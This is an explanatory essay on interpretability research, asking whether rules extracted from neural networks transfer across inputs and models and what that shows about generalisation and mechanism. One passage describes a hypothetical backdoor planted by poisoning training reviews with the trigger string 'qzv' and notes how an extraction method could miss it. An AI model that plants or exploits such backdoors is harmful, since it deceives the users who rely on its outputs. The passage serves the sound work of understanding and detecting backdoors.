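Rules can also differ logically but select nearly the same inputs. The income data has separate columns for marital status, sex and family relationship, so "married and male" and "relationship is husband" describe almost the same people. Comparing the people each rule selects would reveal the overlap. But a researcher would need artificial inputs, such as a person listed as both unmarried and a husband, to find out which columns the network uses.

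### Automata: an exact comparison of behaviour

Automata avoid the problem of equivalent forms. A deterministic finite automaton reads a string one symbol at a time and then accepts or rejects it, and the set of strings it accepts is its language. Each language that such an automaton can recognise has exactly one smallest automaton, apart from the names of its states. So if two smallest automata differ in more than their state names, they accept different sets of strings.

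Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav extract such automata from recurrent networks, which also read one symbol at a time, in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (2017). They use L*, an algorithm that learns an automaton from queries about whether particular strings belong to the language and whether a proposed automaton is correct.

Running the network answers the questions about particular strings. To check a proposed automaton, the method groups the network's internal states into clusters, builds a second automaton from the clusters, and looks for a string that the two automata classify differently. It then runs that string through the network and corrects whichever automaton was wrong. The process ends when the automata match each other or time runs out. A match between them doesn't guarantee that either matches the network.

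Weiss and colleagues trained 54 networks on randomly generated languages, and in 36 cases the extracted automaton accepted exactly the intended language. Transfer across inputs was strong in a set of experiments on languages with ten-state automata, where the extracted automata matched their networks on at least 99.8% of strings on average, even for strings of 1,000 symbols.

Random test strings can still miss a wrong rule. In one study, researchers extracted an automaton from a network trained to recognise balanced parentheses. When they searched for errors with random strings, the resulting automaton matched the network on 94% of the network's training strings but could handle only three levels of nesting. When they used their own search method, the automaton handled eight levels and matched the network on 99.98% of those strings.

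To test transfer across models, a researcher would extract the smallest automaton from each network and check whether the automata are identical. A match shows only that they accept the same strings. Suppose one network recognises strings with an even number of 1s by switching between "even" and "odd" at each 1, while another counts all the 1s and checks the total at the end. The same two-state automaton describes both networks over the lengths they can both handle, although they compute the answer differently. Reducing an automaton to its smallest form makes the comparison exact but removes any trace of this difference.

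The search for errors is useful in itself, because accurate networks rarely differ on ordinary test data. Weiss and colleagues examined a network that recognised simple email addresses with 100% accuracy on 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings. Within seconds, the search found that the network wrongly accepted "25.net" and "5x.nem". A researcher could run such strings through a second network to see whether it makes the same mistakes. The results should stay separate from ordinary fidelity scores, since the search picks out unusual strings.

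The same problem occurs with transformers. *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples* (2024) extracts a similar kind of automaton and finds that a common accuracy measure can give a perfect score even when the transformer has learned the wrong language.

### Programs and feature rules from transformers

Automata and trees describe a network's outputs, while newer methods for transformers also use the network's weights. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) translate small transformers into a version of RASP, a programming language whose operations correspond to those of a transformer. They then remove parts that have little effect on the program's output and simplify the rest.

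The first translation can be very long. For finding the most frequent character in a string, a one-layer network produced 56 lines and a four-layer network produced 16,201,616. Both translations shrank to equivalent three-line programs, which count the characters and choose the most common one.

A program succeeds if it reproduces all of the network's scored predictions on at least 90% of inputs. The researchers trained the networks on strings of up to 50 symbols but tested the programs on strings of up to 150. In the main experiments on algorithmic tasks, extraction succeeded for every network that handled the longer strings well and failed for the others. Six of the networks that failed on longer strings were nearly perfect on short ones. On short strings alone, extraction worked for three of these six, so those three programs matched their networks only within the training range.

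Huang and colleagues also ran a direct test across models, training ten networks per task that differed only in their random seeds. They counted the distinct circuits that remained after pruning and the distinct programs:

| Task | Networks that yielded a program | Distinct circuits | Distinct programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most frequent character | 10 | 7 | 1 |
| Majority of 0s and 1s | 10 | 6 | 1 |
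| Sorting | 10 | 1 | 2 |
| Reverse copying, no repeated symbols | 9 | 5 | 4 |
| Copying, no repeated symbols | 7 | 3 | 3 |
| Copying, no repeated pairs | 7 | 7 | 4 |
| Three interleaved majority tasks | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Counting | 1 | 1 | 1 |

For the first two tasks, all ten networks yielded the same program despite having several different circuits. This is possible because a program doesn't record which layer or attention head performs each step. But 24 of the 80 networks yielded no program, so they couldn't be compared. Counting yielded only one program, so there was nothing to compare it with.

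Simplification can also increase agreement. The method replaces learned operations with ones from a human-designed library when this preserves the network's answers, so two slightly different operations can become identical. Some of the differences between seeds may come from the extraction, which can produce different programs for the same network. Huang and colleagues checked 21 networks for stability, and all sufficiently accurate pruning runs gave the same program for only ten of them.

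In *Weights to Code*, Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026) design a transformer whose weights are easy to turn into programs. Agreement between such networks would be weaker evidence about ordinary transformers, because the design encourages program-like solutions.

Researchers have extracted rules for small parts of real language models. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2025) used sparse autoencoders to find features of individual attention heads in GPT-2 small, then described those features with rules. One feature becomes active when "then" follows an earlier "If". About 100 rules of this kind described most features well.

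The test of transfer across inputs used the rules to predict whether a feature would be active in held-out text. Half of the examples came from the 100 passages that activated the feature most, and the other half didn't activate it at all. This makes prediction easier than it would be on ordinary text, where many activations are weak. The chance level is also high, because a rule that always predicted "active" would have 50% precision and 100% recall, for an F1 score (which combines the two) of 0.67.

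Some rules apply only when something else is absent from the text. One feature responds to web addresses ending in "com", but a distractor, the word "twitter" earlier in the text, suppresses it. For features with distractors, between 5% and 25% of the passages that matched the main pattern also contained the distractor, so a rule that ignored it could still score well on held-out text. When the researchers added distractors, the features became less active, which showed that such a rule was missing a condition.

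Friedman and colleagues studied only one model, so transfer across models remains untested for these rules. To test it, researchers would first have to match features between models, because a feature in GPT-2 has no labelled counterpart in another network. If they matched features by the words that activate them, the rules would be similar partly because of the matching.

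## What shared rules predict: performance on new data

Researchers also use agreement between networks to study generalisation, or how well a network performs on data it did not train on. A network that does much better on its training data than on new data has overfitted: it has learned details of particular examples that don't hold elsewhere. The rules' effects add up to the network's output, so Zhang's group reasons that a network generalises well if its rules do.

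### From comparing inputs to comparing networks

The group's first measure used a single network. In *Explaining Generalization Power of a DNN Using Interactive Concepts*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2023) averaged each interaction's effect over the training inputs of a category, then over the test inputs. They added up the smaller of the two averages for each interaction and divided by the sum of the larger ones. If one interaction averages 1.0 in training and 0.8 in testing, and another averages 0.4 and 0.1, the similarity is (0.8 + 0.1)/(1.0 + 0.4), or about 0.64. An interaction whose average effect changes sign adds nothing to the numerator. In networks for tabular data and handwritten digits, the training and test averages were usually more similar for simple interactions than for complex ones.

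This resembles the coverage test, with the training and test inputs kept apart. It also requires finding the same interaction in many inputs, which He and colleagues consider too expensive for text. They replaced the search with a second network:

1. Train the network of interest on the training data.
2. Train a comparison network on the test data.
3. Extract the interactions of both networks on the same input.
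4. Count an interaction as generalisable if it is salient in both networks and has the same sign.

The comparison network has learned only from the test data, so a rule shared by both networks probably reflects a pattern in both datasets. But one comparison network won't learn every useful rule, so He et al. tried several and counted a rule as generalisable if any of them had it. Adding networks can then only increase the number of rules counted. They leave open whether a rule that appears in only one of many comparison networks really generalises.

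The method needs labelled test data, and anyone who has that data can measure the network's performance directly. The method is therefore mainly useful for attributing good or bad performance to particular rules.

### Two networks trained on separate halves

In 2026, Zhang and colleagues applied the method to VGG-16 image classifiers. They split the training images of Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 categories, into two halves and trained one network on each. They called the second half the "testing set", but either network could have served as the comparison.

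For each order, the generalisable share is the total effect of the shared interactions divided by the total effect of all salient ones. Calculating it separately for positive and negative effects avoids the cancellation that complicates κ. After 256 epochs (passes through the training data), the share was over 70% at order one and 32.75% at order six. It was 42.7% for positive effects and 31.6% for negative ones. If those two figures cover all orders, between 57% and 68% of the total strength of the network's salient interactions came from interactions that the comparison network didn't share.

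The decline with order is hard to interpret because chance agreement also declines. Suppose the variables are ten image blocks, as in the group's other experiments on photographs. If every block matters to both networks, single-block rules can differ only in sign, and random signs would produce 50% agreement. Ten blocks form 210 sets of six. If the comparison network had ten salient AND interactions of order six, a random order-six interaction from the first network would match one of them in set and sign only about 2% of the time. The 32.75% agreement at order six could therefore be further above chance than the 70% at order one. Many of the complex rules were probably not accidental, even though they were less reproducible.

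### Simple rules first, complex rules later

After only eight epochs, most of the effect in these networks came from interactions of orders one and two, and the networks already shared much of it. This fits a pattern that *Two-Phase Dynamics of Interactions* reported in 2024. Training first weakens the medium- and high-order interactions of the untrained network and strengthens the low-order ones. In the second phase, interactions of increasing order appear. This phase begins at about the time the gap between training loss and test loss starts to widen. (Loss measures error and is high when a network gives the correct answers a low probability.) Ren and colleagues found the same two phases in networks for images, text and 3D shapes.

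He and colleagues used their comparison network to follow generalisation as well as order, and divided the later part of training in two:

| Stage | Interactions | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Mostly medium order, and few are generalisable | None yet |
| Phase 1 | Noise disappears and simple, generalisable interactions grow | Generalisation improves |
| Phase 2 | New interactions become more complex and less generalisable | Test loss falls more slowly than training loss |
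| Phase 3 | New interactions are mostly complex and rarely generalise | Training loss keeps falling, while test loss levels off or rises |

Ren and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation of the order in which rules appear. They treat training as an attempt to fit a set of true rules while noise in the network's parameters disturbs the triggers that switch each rule on. In their model, Ren and colleagues give the noise on the trigger for a set T a variance of 2^|T|σ². If the noise terms are independent, the expected squared error is the ordinary squared error plus

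σ² Σ_T 2^|T| w_T²

where w_T is the effect of the rule over T. The extra term penalises complexity: an effect of a given size costs 32 times as much at order six as at order one. Early in training, σ² is large and the best fit relies on simple rules. Ren and colleagues assume that σ² shrinks as training continues, which makes complex rules affordable. The predicted distributions over orders match those in real networks well.

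This explains why the network learns complex rules late, but not why those rules should fail on new data. In the model, the network gets closer to the true rules, some of which may be complex, as the noise disappears. He and colleagues acknowledge that only experiments support the link between high order and poor generalisation.

In one of those experiments, Zhou and colleagues trained image classifiers with up to 30% of the labels wrong. More wrong labels usually led to stronger high-order interactions, which supports the link, since networks have to memorise wrong labels.

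Another of their experiments shows that simple rules can also be wrong. They trained a small network on a function consisting of a single AND rule. When the rule involved many variables, the network first learned a mixture of simpler rules, then gradually dropped them. Two networks stopped halfway through training would probably share many of these incorrect rules, because both would be approximating the same function.

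*Revisiting Generalization Power of a DNN in Terms of Symbolic Interactions* tries to separate the two kinds of rule without a comparison network. It proposes that generalisable interactions weaken steadily as order increases, while non-generalisable ones are strongest at medium orders. In four kinds of network, the interactions gained during overfitting did peak at medium orders. But this evidence covers only the total strength at each order, so it can't show whether a particular rule generalises.

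### Removing the private rules

He and colleagues also tested whether private rules cause overfitting. They subtracted the effects of these rules from the output scores of nine image and language networks, then recalculated the losses. The gap between training and test loss shrank considerably, mainly because training loss rose while test loss barely changed. They conclude that non-generalisable interactions directly cause the gap.

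This result is less convincing because the comparison network was trained on the test inputs and their correct labels. Its rules should tend to favour the right answer on those inputs, so keeping only the rules it shares tends to keep helpful ones. It has no such advantage on the other network's training inputs, because it wasn't trained on them. The procedure could therefore narrow the gap even if the private rules were no more overfitted than the others.

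A comparison network trained on a third dataset would remove this imbalance. If the gap still shrank, that would be much stronger evidence that private rules cause overfitting.

### Which inputs a network overfits

Overfitting doesn't affect all inputs equally. *Randomness of Low-Layer Parameters Determines Confusing Samples in Terms of Interaction Representations* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) found that, late in training, complex interactions whose effects largely cancel appear on only some inputs. The paper calls these inputs confusing samples. Many also have a high loss, but the two groups don't fully overlap. Some high-loss inputs have few interactions, and a network can classify some confusing samples with high confidence.

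Two networks with similar accuracy usually had very different confusing samples, even when they shared an architecture and differed only in their random starting values. To find out why, the researchers copied the early layers of a trained network into pairs of new networks and varied the rest:

| Early layers | Other difference between the networks | Confusing samples |
|---|---|---|
| Different | None | Very different |
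| Same | Training examples | Similar |
| Same | Starting values of the later layers | Similar |
| Same | Architecture of the later layers | Similar |

In one experiment on CIFAR-10 photographs, sharing only the first layer was enough to give the networks similar confusing samples. The researchers identified these samples by the average order of their interactions and used scatter plots to compare the networks. The plots show a clear pattern but not the proportion of samples that matched.

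The choice of comparison network therefore matters. If it starts from different random values, it will probably overfit different inputs, which helps to expose rules that only the first network learned. If the two networks have the same early layers, they may overfit the same inputs and so share overfitted rules, which the method would wrongly count as generalisable. Language models fine-tuned from a common original might have this problem. However, the experiments compared only average orders, so it remains unclear whether the networks shared the rules themselves.

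### Fine-tuning and changes to the prompt

*Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* uses "generalisable" in a looser sense, because its comparison model was not trained on the test data. During roughly the first 1,000 steps of fine-tuning, the models gained few new interactions, and a relatively high proportion of their strength came from interactions the comparison model also had. Later they gained many complex interactions that the comparison model mostly lacked, while the gap between training and test loss grew. The paper suggests using this change to decide when to stop fine-tuning.

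The paper also predicts the next token from one group of interactions at a time. Interactions that the model kept throughout fine-tuning, or gained early, gave a lower test loss than those it removed or gained late. Part of this result follows from arithmetic. On the log-odds scale, any group whose effects cancel completely gives the target token a probability of 0.5, while a group with a positive total gives it a higher probability and therefore a lower loss. The paper had already found that the removed and late interactions mostly cancel, so the loss comparison adds little independent evidence that they are unreliable.

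A study from Tongji University shows that rules can fail to recur for reasons unrelated to overfitting. In *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 50 open language models multiple-choice questions and changed only the formatting around them, such as "Answers" to "ANSWERS". The variables were the words in the question and options, which stayed the same.

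They called an interaction unstable if its sign reversed or its size more than doubled or halved. In the examples shown, 60% to 80% of the salient interactions were unstable even when the model gave the same answer. When the answer changed, about half of the interactions across the full set of questions reversed sign, and only 2.7% to 6.8% were stable. Simple interactions were the most stable, and larger models within a family were generally more stable than smaller ones.

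Here each model is compared with itself, so its training data can't explain the differences. A rule missing from a second network may likewise depend on small features of the context, or the extraction may be unstable. Repeating the extraction with identical formatting and measuring how often the results agree would help to separate these explanations.

### A good pattern or an accurate description?

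If transfer measures generalisation, it is a problematic test of faithfulness, because a network may also rely on rules that don't generalise. Suppose a training set contains a photograph of a dog labelled "cat", and a network memorises it. The network's score for "cat" is 3, of which −1 comes from shared rules and +4 from a private rule over five image blocks. An explanation that left out the private rule would wrongly predict that the network rejects "cat". The private rule is therefore the most important part of a faithful explanation, even though it is useless for recognising cats.

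Private rules made up more than half of the total effect in the Tiny-ImageNet experiment, and removing them raised the training loss of the networks that He and colleagues studied. If these rules mark overfitting, they are part of how an overfitted network decides. Sharing then measures the quality of what the network learned, and a low share may accurately reflect a bad network.

Zhang and colleagues instead treat the link between interactions and generalisation as evidence that the interactions are faithful. If the interactions were only a mathematical rewriting, it would be surprising for complex ones to appear just as the network begins to overfit. This is a reasonable argument that extraction detects a real change in the network. But overfitting might only make the scores on masked inputs more erratic, and erratic scores produce complex interactions whether or not the network uses the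 corresponding rules.

One could test the group's argument by checking whether the generalisable share predicts test performance across many networks with similar training loss. It should predict performance better than simpler measures, such as how often the two networks choose the same label or how badly a sum of single-variable effects fits the masked scores. If those measures predicted performance equally well, the link with generalisation would give little support to the particular rules.

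The two readings also differ in what they predict about private rules. To test this, researchers could take shared and private rules of the same order and strength from one network, then replace the relevant image blocks with blocks from other photographs instead of masking them. If the shared rules predicted the resulting scores much better, many private rules would probably be artefacts of extraction, and being shared would be evidence that a rule describes the network accurately. If both kinds predicted the scores equally well, the private rules would belong in the explanation too, and sharing would indicate only which rules are likely to work on new data. Researchers could test this more directly by planting private rules in networks.

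## What agreement between models says about mechanism

Two networks can share a rule that works well on new data and still compute it differently. The inputs to the extraction determine whether the transfer tests could detect this difference.

### Extraction uses only outputs

Extraction works only from the table of scores on masked inputs and the researcher's settings. It uses no weights, neurons or layers. If networks A and B give the same score to every masked input, their AND effects must also be the same, because

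I_A(S) − I_B(S) = Σ_{T⊆S} (−1)^{|S|−|T|} [v_A(x_T) − v_B(x_T)]

and every bracket is zero. The sparse fit works from the same table, so identical scores and settings give identical lists of AND and OR rules.

For AND effects, the reverse also holds. Two networks with identical AND effects have identical scores, because universal matching means we can rebuild the scores from the effects. A complete list of AND effects therefore contains the same information as the score table.

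Small differences between the models' scores can grow with the order of the effect, as noise does. If the scores differ by at most δ, an effect of order k differs by at most 2^k δ.

Here are two invented networks that score a review. In the formulas, each word is 1 when present and 0 when masked:

- **The conjunction network** computes max(0, great + fun − 1).
- **The subtraction network** computes great − max(0, great − fun).

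Each has a hidden unit that computes the "max" part:

| Words present | Conjunction network: hidden unit | Output | Subtraction network: hidden unit | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| great | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| fun | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| great, fun | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The outputs match in every row, so extraction gives both networks the same single rule: "great" AND "fun" adds 1. The overlap is 100%. But the conjunction network's unit detects the two words together, while the subtraction network's unit detects "great" without "fun". Fixing the unit at zero would stop the conjunction network from ever scoring 1, whereas the subtraction network would score 1 whenever "great" is present. (Jacovi and Goldberg's Model Assumption, which equates the same predictions with the same reasoning, rules out such a pair.)

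### The Clock and the Pizza

Trained networks may also differ in this way. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) studied small transformers trained on modular addition, which wraps around like the hours on a clock, where 10 + 3 = 1. Their task used 59 numbers instead of 12.

Many of the networks represented the numbers as points on a circle. Zhong and colleagues describe two ways to get from there to the answer:

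- **The Clock** adds the angles of the two points and reads off the number at the resulting angle. This requires multiplication, which a transformer's attention mechanism can provide.
- **The Pizza** averages the two points, which gives a point inside the circle. All pairs with the same sum have averages on the same line through the centre, so the network only has to find the line. This requires absolute values, which ordinary layers can easily compute.

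Zhong and colleagues attribute the Clock algorithm to a network with standard attention and the Pizza algorithm to one with fixed attention. Both networks were perfectly accurate. When they varied attention strength between these extremes, networks switched fairly sharply from one algorithm to the other.

The Pizza works poorly when two numbers are on opposite sides of the circle, because they average to a point near the centre, where all the lines meet. The network compensates by using several circles with the numbers in different orders. When the researchers kept only one circle, the Pizza network's accuracy dropped to 32.8%. With three circles, it was 91.4%, while the Clock network's accuracy stayed at 100%.

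This weakness also appears in the scores. On a single circle, the Clock's score for a candidate answer c is cos(w(a+b−c)), where w sets the spacing of the numbers. The Pizza's score is the same expression multiplied by |cos(w(a−b)/2)|, so it shrinks as a and b move apart on the circle. The Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in the fixed-attention network's scores on each isolated circle, and the Clock formula for about 75%.

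Zhong and colleagues did not extract interactions, but their formulas make it possible to work out what extraction would find. Suppose we explain the score for the correct answer on one circle, and mask a number by replacing its point with the centre of the circle. The AND effects are then approximately:

| Positions of a and b | Clock: a alone | b alone | Pair | Pizza: a alone | b alone | Pair |
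|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same point | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A quarter-circle apart | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.71 |
| Opposite points | 0 | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |

When a and b are the same, the two algorithms share no rules, and an overlap test would correctly report a difference. When a and b are a quarter-circle apart, both algorithms have a single positive rule for the pair, and the test would report full agreement. Disagreement can therefore tell us about mechanism when different algorithms affect the scores differently, but agreement on one input can't show that the algorithms are the same.

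### How different are they really?

In the later paper *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that the Clock and the Pizza are versions of one abstract algorithm, rather than separate mechanisms. The algorithm is based on the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets us identify a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13. In the networks, each group of neurons narrows the answer to a set of candidates, and together the groups single out one. McCracken and colleagues compare the abstract algorithm to a search algorithm that programmers can implement with different data structures.

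In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) examined groups of neurons in the first layer after attention in trained Clock and Pizza networks that Zhong and colleagues had published. In both networks, two dimensions captured more than 99% of the variation within a group, and the points formed the disc expected of a Pizza. They conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice". The points in that layer formed a different shape, a torus (the surface of a ring doughnut), only in a network that received the two numbers side by side, without adding or mixing them first.

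The networks differ despite their similar geometry. Zhong and colleagues measured how little the correct answer's score depended on the distance between a and b, on a scale from 0 to 1. The result was 0.17 for the Pizza network and 0.85 for the Clock network. The two networks can therefore share an algorithm at one level of detail and differ at another, so anyone claiming that they have the same mechanism needs to state the level.

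The circular arrangement may be less universal than it seems, although *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) calls it a robust regularity across studies of modular addition. By the strict criterion that Zhong and colleagues used, only 34% of their one-layer transformers and 6% to 12% of their deeper ones were circular. Some of the others arranged the numbers along a line or a three-dimensional curve.

### Real rules that should not transfer

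Disagreement between networks doesn't show that a rule is unfaithful either. Suppose an attacker plants a backdoor (a hidden behaviour) in a network by adding reviews that contain the meaningless string "qzv" to its training set and labelling them all positive. The trained network adds 6 to the positive score whenever "qzv" appears. Extraction finds this rule, but a network trained on clean data doesn't have it, so the rule fails the model-to-model test even though the first network uses it.

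The same applies to memorised facts. If a language model has memorised a private person's phone number from one web page, the person's first name and surname may form a strong AND rule for the next digit. We wouldn't expect a model that never trained on that page to have the same rule.

The result also depends on the comparison network. If both networks trained on the poisoned reviews, the "qzv" rule would transfer perfectly.

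Lou and colleagues say that interactions not shared between models usually represent overfitted patterns. They see their work as a step towards calibrating language models against one another, much as people correct their reasoning by talking to others. Removing the non-shared interactions might improve a model by deleting its backdoors, but it could also delete facts that only that model has learned.

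Their procedure could miss a backdoor. It picks its ten variables from the semantically meaningful words in a prompt, so it would probably exclude "qzv". The string would then remain in every masked input, and the base value would include its effect.

Transfer and faithfulness can therefore occur in any combination:

| | The rule describes how the network computes its output | The rule does not |
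|---|---|---|
| **It transfers** | Two sentiment networks both have a unit that detects "not good" and lowers the score | Two face classifiers both react to the grey patch that masks the nose, which produces a rule about the nose |
| **It does not transfer** | Only one network has the "qzv" backdoor | Noise in one network's scores produces a spurious rule over six words |

Transfer is still useful evidence if faithful rules transfer more often than unfaithful ones. Suppose 50 of 100 extracted rules are faithful, and 60% of the faithful rules transfer but only 20% of the unfaithful ones do. Then 40 rules transfer, and 30 of them (75%) are faithful. The 60 that don't transfer include 20 faithful rules, so discarding all 60 would remove two-fifths of the faithful rules. To learn the actual rates, researchers need a separate way to check which rules are faithful.

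### The case for describing the whole network

Zhang and colleagues attribute interactions to the whole network, so they could reply that they never claimed to identify its parts. They describe extraction as projecting the network's inference patterns, which may be of many types, onto the space of AND and OR rules.

The idea of a projection fits the mathematics well because different networks can have the same accurate projection, just as objects of different shapes can cast the same shadow. The conjunction and subtraction networks, for example, have the same projection. A shared rule therefore shows that two networks respond alike to masking, but not how each produces the response.

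Zhang and colleagues also emphasise that their proof of sparsity doesn't depend on a network's architecture, and suggest that similar patterns may emerge in other black-box systems. This generality makes the result more widely useful, but we can't use the theorem to infer what is inside a black box, because it applies to any black box with suitable outputs.

They add that interactions transfer between samples and models while individual neurons do not, and suggest that interactions may therefore be more fundamental. They report no experiment that compares the two. The comparison is also uneven, because interactions refer to variables that people have already matched, such as "front wheel". Neurons have no such labels, and their positions are arbitrary because swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their connections, leaves the network's outputs unchanged. Researchers therefore have to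 match neurons by their behavior.

This works well for modular addition. McCracken and colleagues found that a typical neuron's activation rises and falls in a wave as the input number increases, and that the number of cycles varies between neurons and networks. A neuron might complete 21 cycles between 0 and 58. If we relabel each number x as the remainder of 21x divided by 59, the same neuron completes one cycle. After relabelling, neurons from the Clock, the Pizza and a simpler network look alike. The neuron's own frequency determines the relabelling, so the researchers have little freedom to choose one that creates a match.

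Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found the same similarity across hundreds of trained networks. They recorded which pair of numbers activated each neuron most, then compared the distributions of these pairs between types of network. The distributions for networks with fixed and trainable attention were 0.024 apart, while their distances from the distribution for a simpler network without attention were 0.097 and 0.124.

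Neurons can therefore transfer between networks, at least on this task. But the task is very regular, so the results are only weak evidence about neurons in language models. Huang and colleagues found that transformers with different circuits can yield the same program. This gives Zhang's group some support, but those programs came from the networks' weights, which are not used to compute interactions.

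### Following rules through the layers

Zhang's group has also tried to connect interactions to a network's internal layers. Cheng, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Layerwise Change of Knowledge in Neural Networks*, proceeded as follows:

1. Freeze the trained network and choose a layer.
2. Train a linear classifier to do the network's task from that layer's activity alone.
3. Extract AND and OR interactions from the classifier's scores on masked inputs.
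4. Compare them with the interactions extracted from the network's final output.

If a rule has an effect of 0.8 at the chosen layer and 0.5 at the output, 0.5 counts as shared and 0.3 as forgotten. If the two effects have different signs, nothing counts as shared.

Cheng and colleagues applied this to classifiers for digits, small photographs and sentence sentiment. In most networks, the early and middle layers already contained much of the final set of interactions, along with many redundant ones that disappeared in later layers. High-order interactions, however, appeared late and often only partially.

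They also compared layers from different networks, and again found more agreement on simple rules, which involve few variables. A smaller number of possible simple rules can't fully explain this, because ten variables form 45 sets of two and 45 sets of eight, yet agreement was higher at low orders (fewer variables per rule) than at the matching high orders. However, networks also have more salient rules at low orders, which raises chance agreement there.

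The method shows where in the network the information for a rule becomes easy to read, which a list extracted from the output can't show. But the researchers trained the linear classifier themselves, and it may use information that the rest of the network ignores. Suppose an early layer carries the background colour, and later layers never use it. A classifier trained on that early layer might still use the colour. A rule about the background would then appear at the early layer and vanish by the output, as if the network had used it and then discarded it. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge known limitations of such classifiers and discuss remedies. To find out what the later layers use, researchers need to change the early layer's activity and observe the effect.

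### Changing internal states

An interchange intervention does this by moving part of a network's internal state from one input to another. For the rule "great" AND "fun", it would work like this:

1. Propose an algorithm with an intermediate variable. Here, "both" is 1 if the two words are present and 0 otherwise, and the output equals "both".
2. Choose the part of the network that might hold this variable, such as the hidden unit.
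3. Run the network on a source input and record the unit's value.
4. Run it on a base input, but replace the unit's value with the recorded one.
5. Make the same replacement in the algorithm and compare the outputs.

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of replacements after which the network's output matches the algorithm's. With four possible inputs, there are 16 combinations of source and base. The conjunction network matches the algorithm in all 16, but the subtraction network matches in only eight. For example, if the source has neither word and the base has both, the algorithm predicts 0. The subtraction network's unit is 0 on both inputs, so the replacement leaves the output at 1.

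A different algorithm fits the subtraction network's unit perfectly. It computes the intermediate variable "'great' without 'fun'" and subtracts it from "great". The intervention therefore distinguishes two networks that could not be told apart by comparing their interactions.

An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network when matched interventions on the two always have matching results. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that such agreement alone doesn't show where the network represents each of the algorithm's variables. Showing this requires an alignment, which assigns a separate part of the network to each variable.

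### Many explanations pass

The researcher has a lot of freedom in choosing the parts. The subtraction network has another unit, which carries "great", and the network's output is that unit minus the "'great' without 'fun'" unit. If we replace the difference between the two units and leave their sum alone, the "both" algorithm now matches all 16 outputs, so two algorithms fit the same network. But the difference is already the network's output, so this match is weak evidence of how the network computed it.

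Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, measured how common such ambiguity is in networks small enough to search exhaustively. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They then looked for explanations in two ways:

- **Starting from circuits**, they found 85 parts of the network that computed XOR perfectly by themselves. Each had an average of 536 consistent interpretations as a series of logic gates.
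- **Starting from algorithms**, they tested two ways to build XOR from simpler gates. They found 159 ways to map these onto the network with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, and both algorithms had perfect mappings.

One tiny network has about 45,700 explanations, most of them incompatible with one another. The sparse list of interactions for XOR has two rules, +1 for OR and −1 for AND, and it is the same whichever internal explanation is right.

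When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect mapping, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number of interpretations, up to about four tasks. Preferring the simplest explanation didn't identify a unique one.

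Méloux and colleagues suggest that having incompatible explanations of a network may not matter if an explanation only has to predict or control the network. The incompatibility matters more for faithfulness, because the explanations can't all describe how the network reaches its output.

More flexible mappings make the problem worse. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under fairly weak assumptions, an unrestricted mapping can align any network with any algorithm. One assumption is that different inputs produce different internal states. Each state then identifies its input, so a sufficiently powerful mapping can perform the algorithm's computation itself.

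One experiment tested language models with random weights on completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". The untrained models couldn't do the task, but complex mappings still aligned them with an algorithm for it, with 100% interchange intervention accuracy. A perfect score is therefore weak evidence that a model implements an algorithm unless the researcher limits how complex the mapping can be.

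Researchers usually allow only linear mappings, in which each variable corresponds to certain directions in the network's activity. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) discusses whether this is too strict or too permissive. It notes that small recurrent networks can represent variables non-linearly, but that no causal variable was known to have a non-linear representation in a pretrained large language model.

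*Parasite Features* (2026) shows that linear mappings can also mislead by linking causally unrelated features that together imitate the proposed variable. In one experiment, such a mapping made the gender of a sentence's subject seem to control whether the verb was singular or plural. Mappings that only rotate the network's activity avoid some of these false pathways, but they fail on tasks that need more flexibility.

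### Testing a shared rule from the inside

Interventions are the best available complement to the transfer tests, because an intervention test can fail even when the models' interactions agree. Suppose two sentiment networks share the rule that "not" and "good" together subtract 2.5 from the score. A researcher could use one set of sentences to look for a direction in each network's activity that represents the presence of "not good". In new sentences containing "not good", switching that direction off should raise the score by about 2.5 and leave the effects of unrelated rules unchanged.

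Running the same search on untrained copies would show how much the mapping can achieve without a trained network. Sutter and colleagues found that the mapping needed for a perfect score became simpler as training progressed, so the mapping's complexity is informative as well as its accuracy. If a single direction worked in both trained networks but not in the untrained copies, that would be good evidence that both trained networks represent "not good" as a step towards the score. If it worked in only one, the other might produce the same 2.5 in a different way, or represent the step in a form that a single direction can't capture.
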